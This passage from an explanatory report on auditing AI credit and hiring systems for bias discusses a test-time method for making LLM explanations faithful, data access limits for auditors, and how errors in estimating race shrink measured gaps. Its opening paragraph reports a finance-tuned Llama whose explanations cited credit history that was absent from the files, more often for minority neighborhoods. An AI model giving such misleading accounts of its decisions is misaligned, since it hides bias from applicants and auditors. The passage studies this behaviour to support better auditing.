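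*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that omit a real influence from explanations that cite a factor that had no influence. In the mortgage audit, a finance-trained version of Llama appears to have given explanations of the second kind. It often cited credit history, and did so more for minority neighborhoods, although the files held no credit information.

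Luo and colleagues deal with omissions by changing the decision instead of the explanation. A second model deletes from the question any facts that the explanation does not cite, and the original model answers again. If the explanation did not cite gender, for example, the model gives its final answer without seeing it. In tests with planted hints on two small models, the correlation between a fact's influence and how often explanations cited it rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. The method depends on the second model finding every uncited fact, and like any deletion, it leaves proxies in place.

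A company that wants to hide a ground can make its explanations look innocent, so an auditor should test the system itself.

### What an auditor needs

Testing with matched pairs requires only the ability to submit files and see the results, but testers often lack even that. Agarwal and colleagues could test models that anyone can download, but not the systems that lenders run with their own instructions and data. Tracing a proxy also requires the training records, and looking for a trait in a model's internal activity requires the model itself. The applicants suing Workday cannot see its own bias tests because of legal privilege. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, as Gao and colleagues note, but these audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, which addresses only one of the four questions.

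To compare groups, an auditor also has to know who belongs to each one. In the United States, mortgage lenders collect this information, but most other lenders are not allowed to ask for it. Auditors can estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in these estimates make any gap look smaller. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of one group and 20% of another, the groups are the same size, and the estimate is right for 80% of people in each. The people labeled as the first group will have a refusal rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, and those labeled as the second will have a rate of 24%, so a gap of 20 points will look like 12.

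An auditor also needs a list of forbidden grounds before starting. A model that reads whole files reacts to nearly everything in them, and someone who tests 200 features will find about 10 that seem to matter by chance alone. For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main comparison before collecting any data. British law supplies part of the list. Sargeant and Magnusson name nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, religion or belief, disability, pregnancy or maternity, marriage or civil partnership, sexual orientation and gender reassignment. Courts have also treated being married as a stand-in for heterosexuality, because for a long time only opposite-sex couples could marry.

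No statute lists the shops a person uses as a protected characteristic. An audit of American Express that checked only for protected characteristics would therefore have flagged Kevin Johnson's shopping trip only if it was a proxy for one. A company could also ask its customers which grounds they consider unfair and check for those. Kiviat's respondents, for example, rated grocery purchases among the least fair data for an insurer or lender to use.
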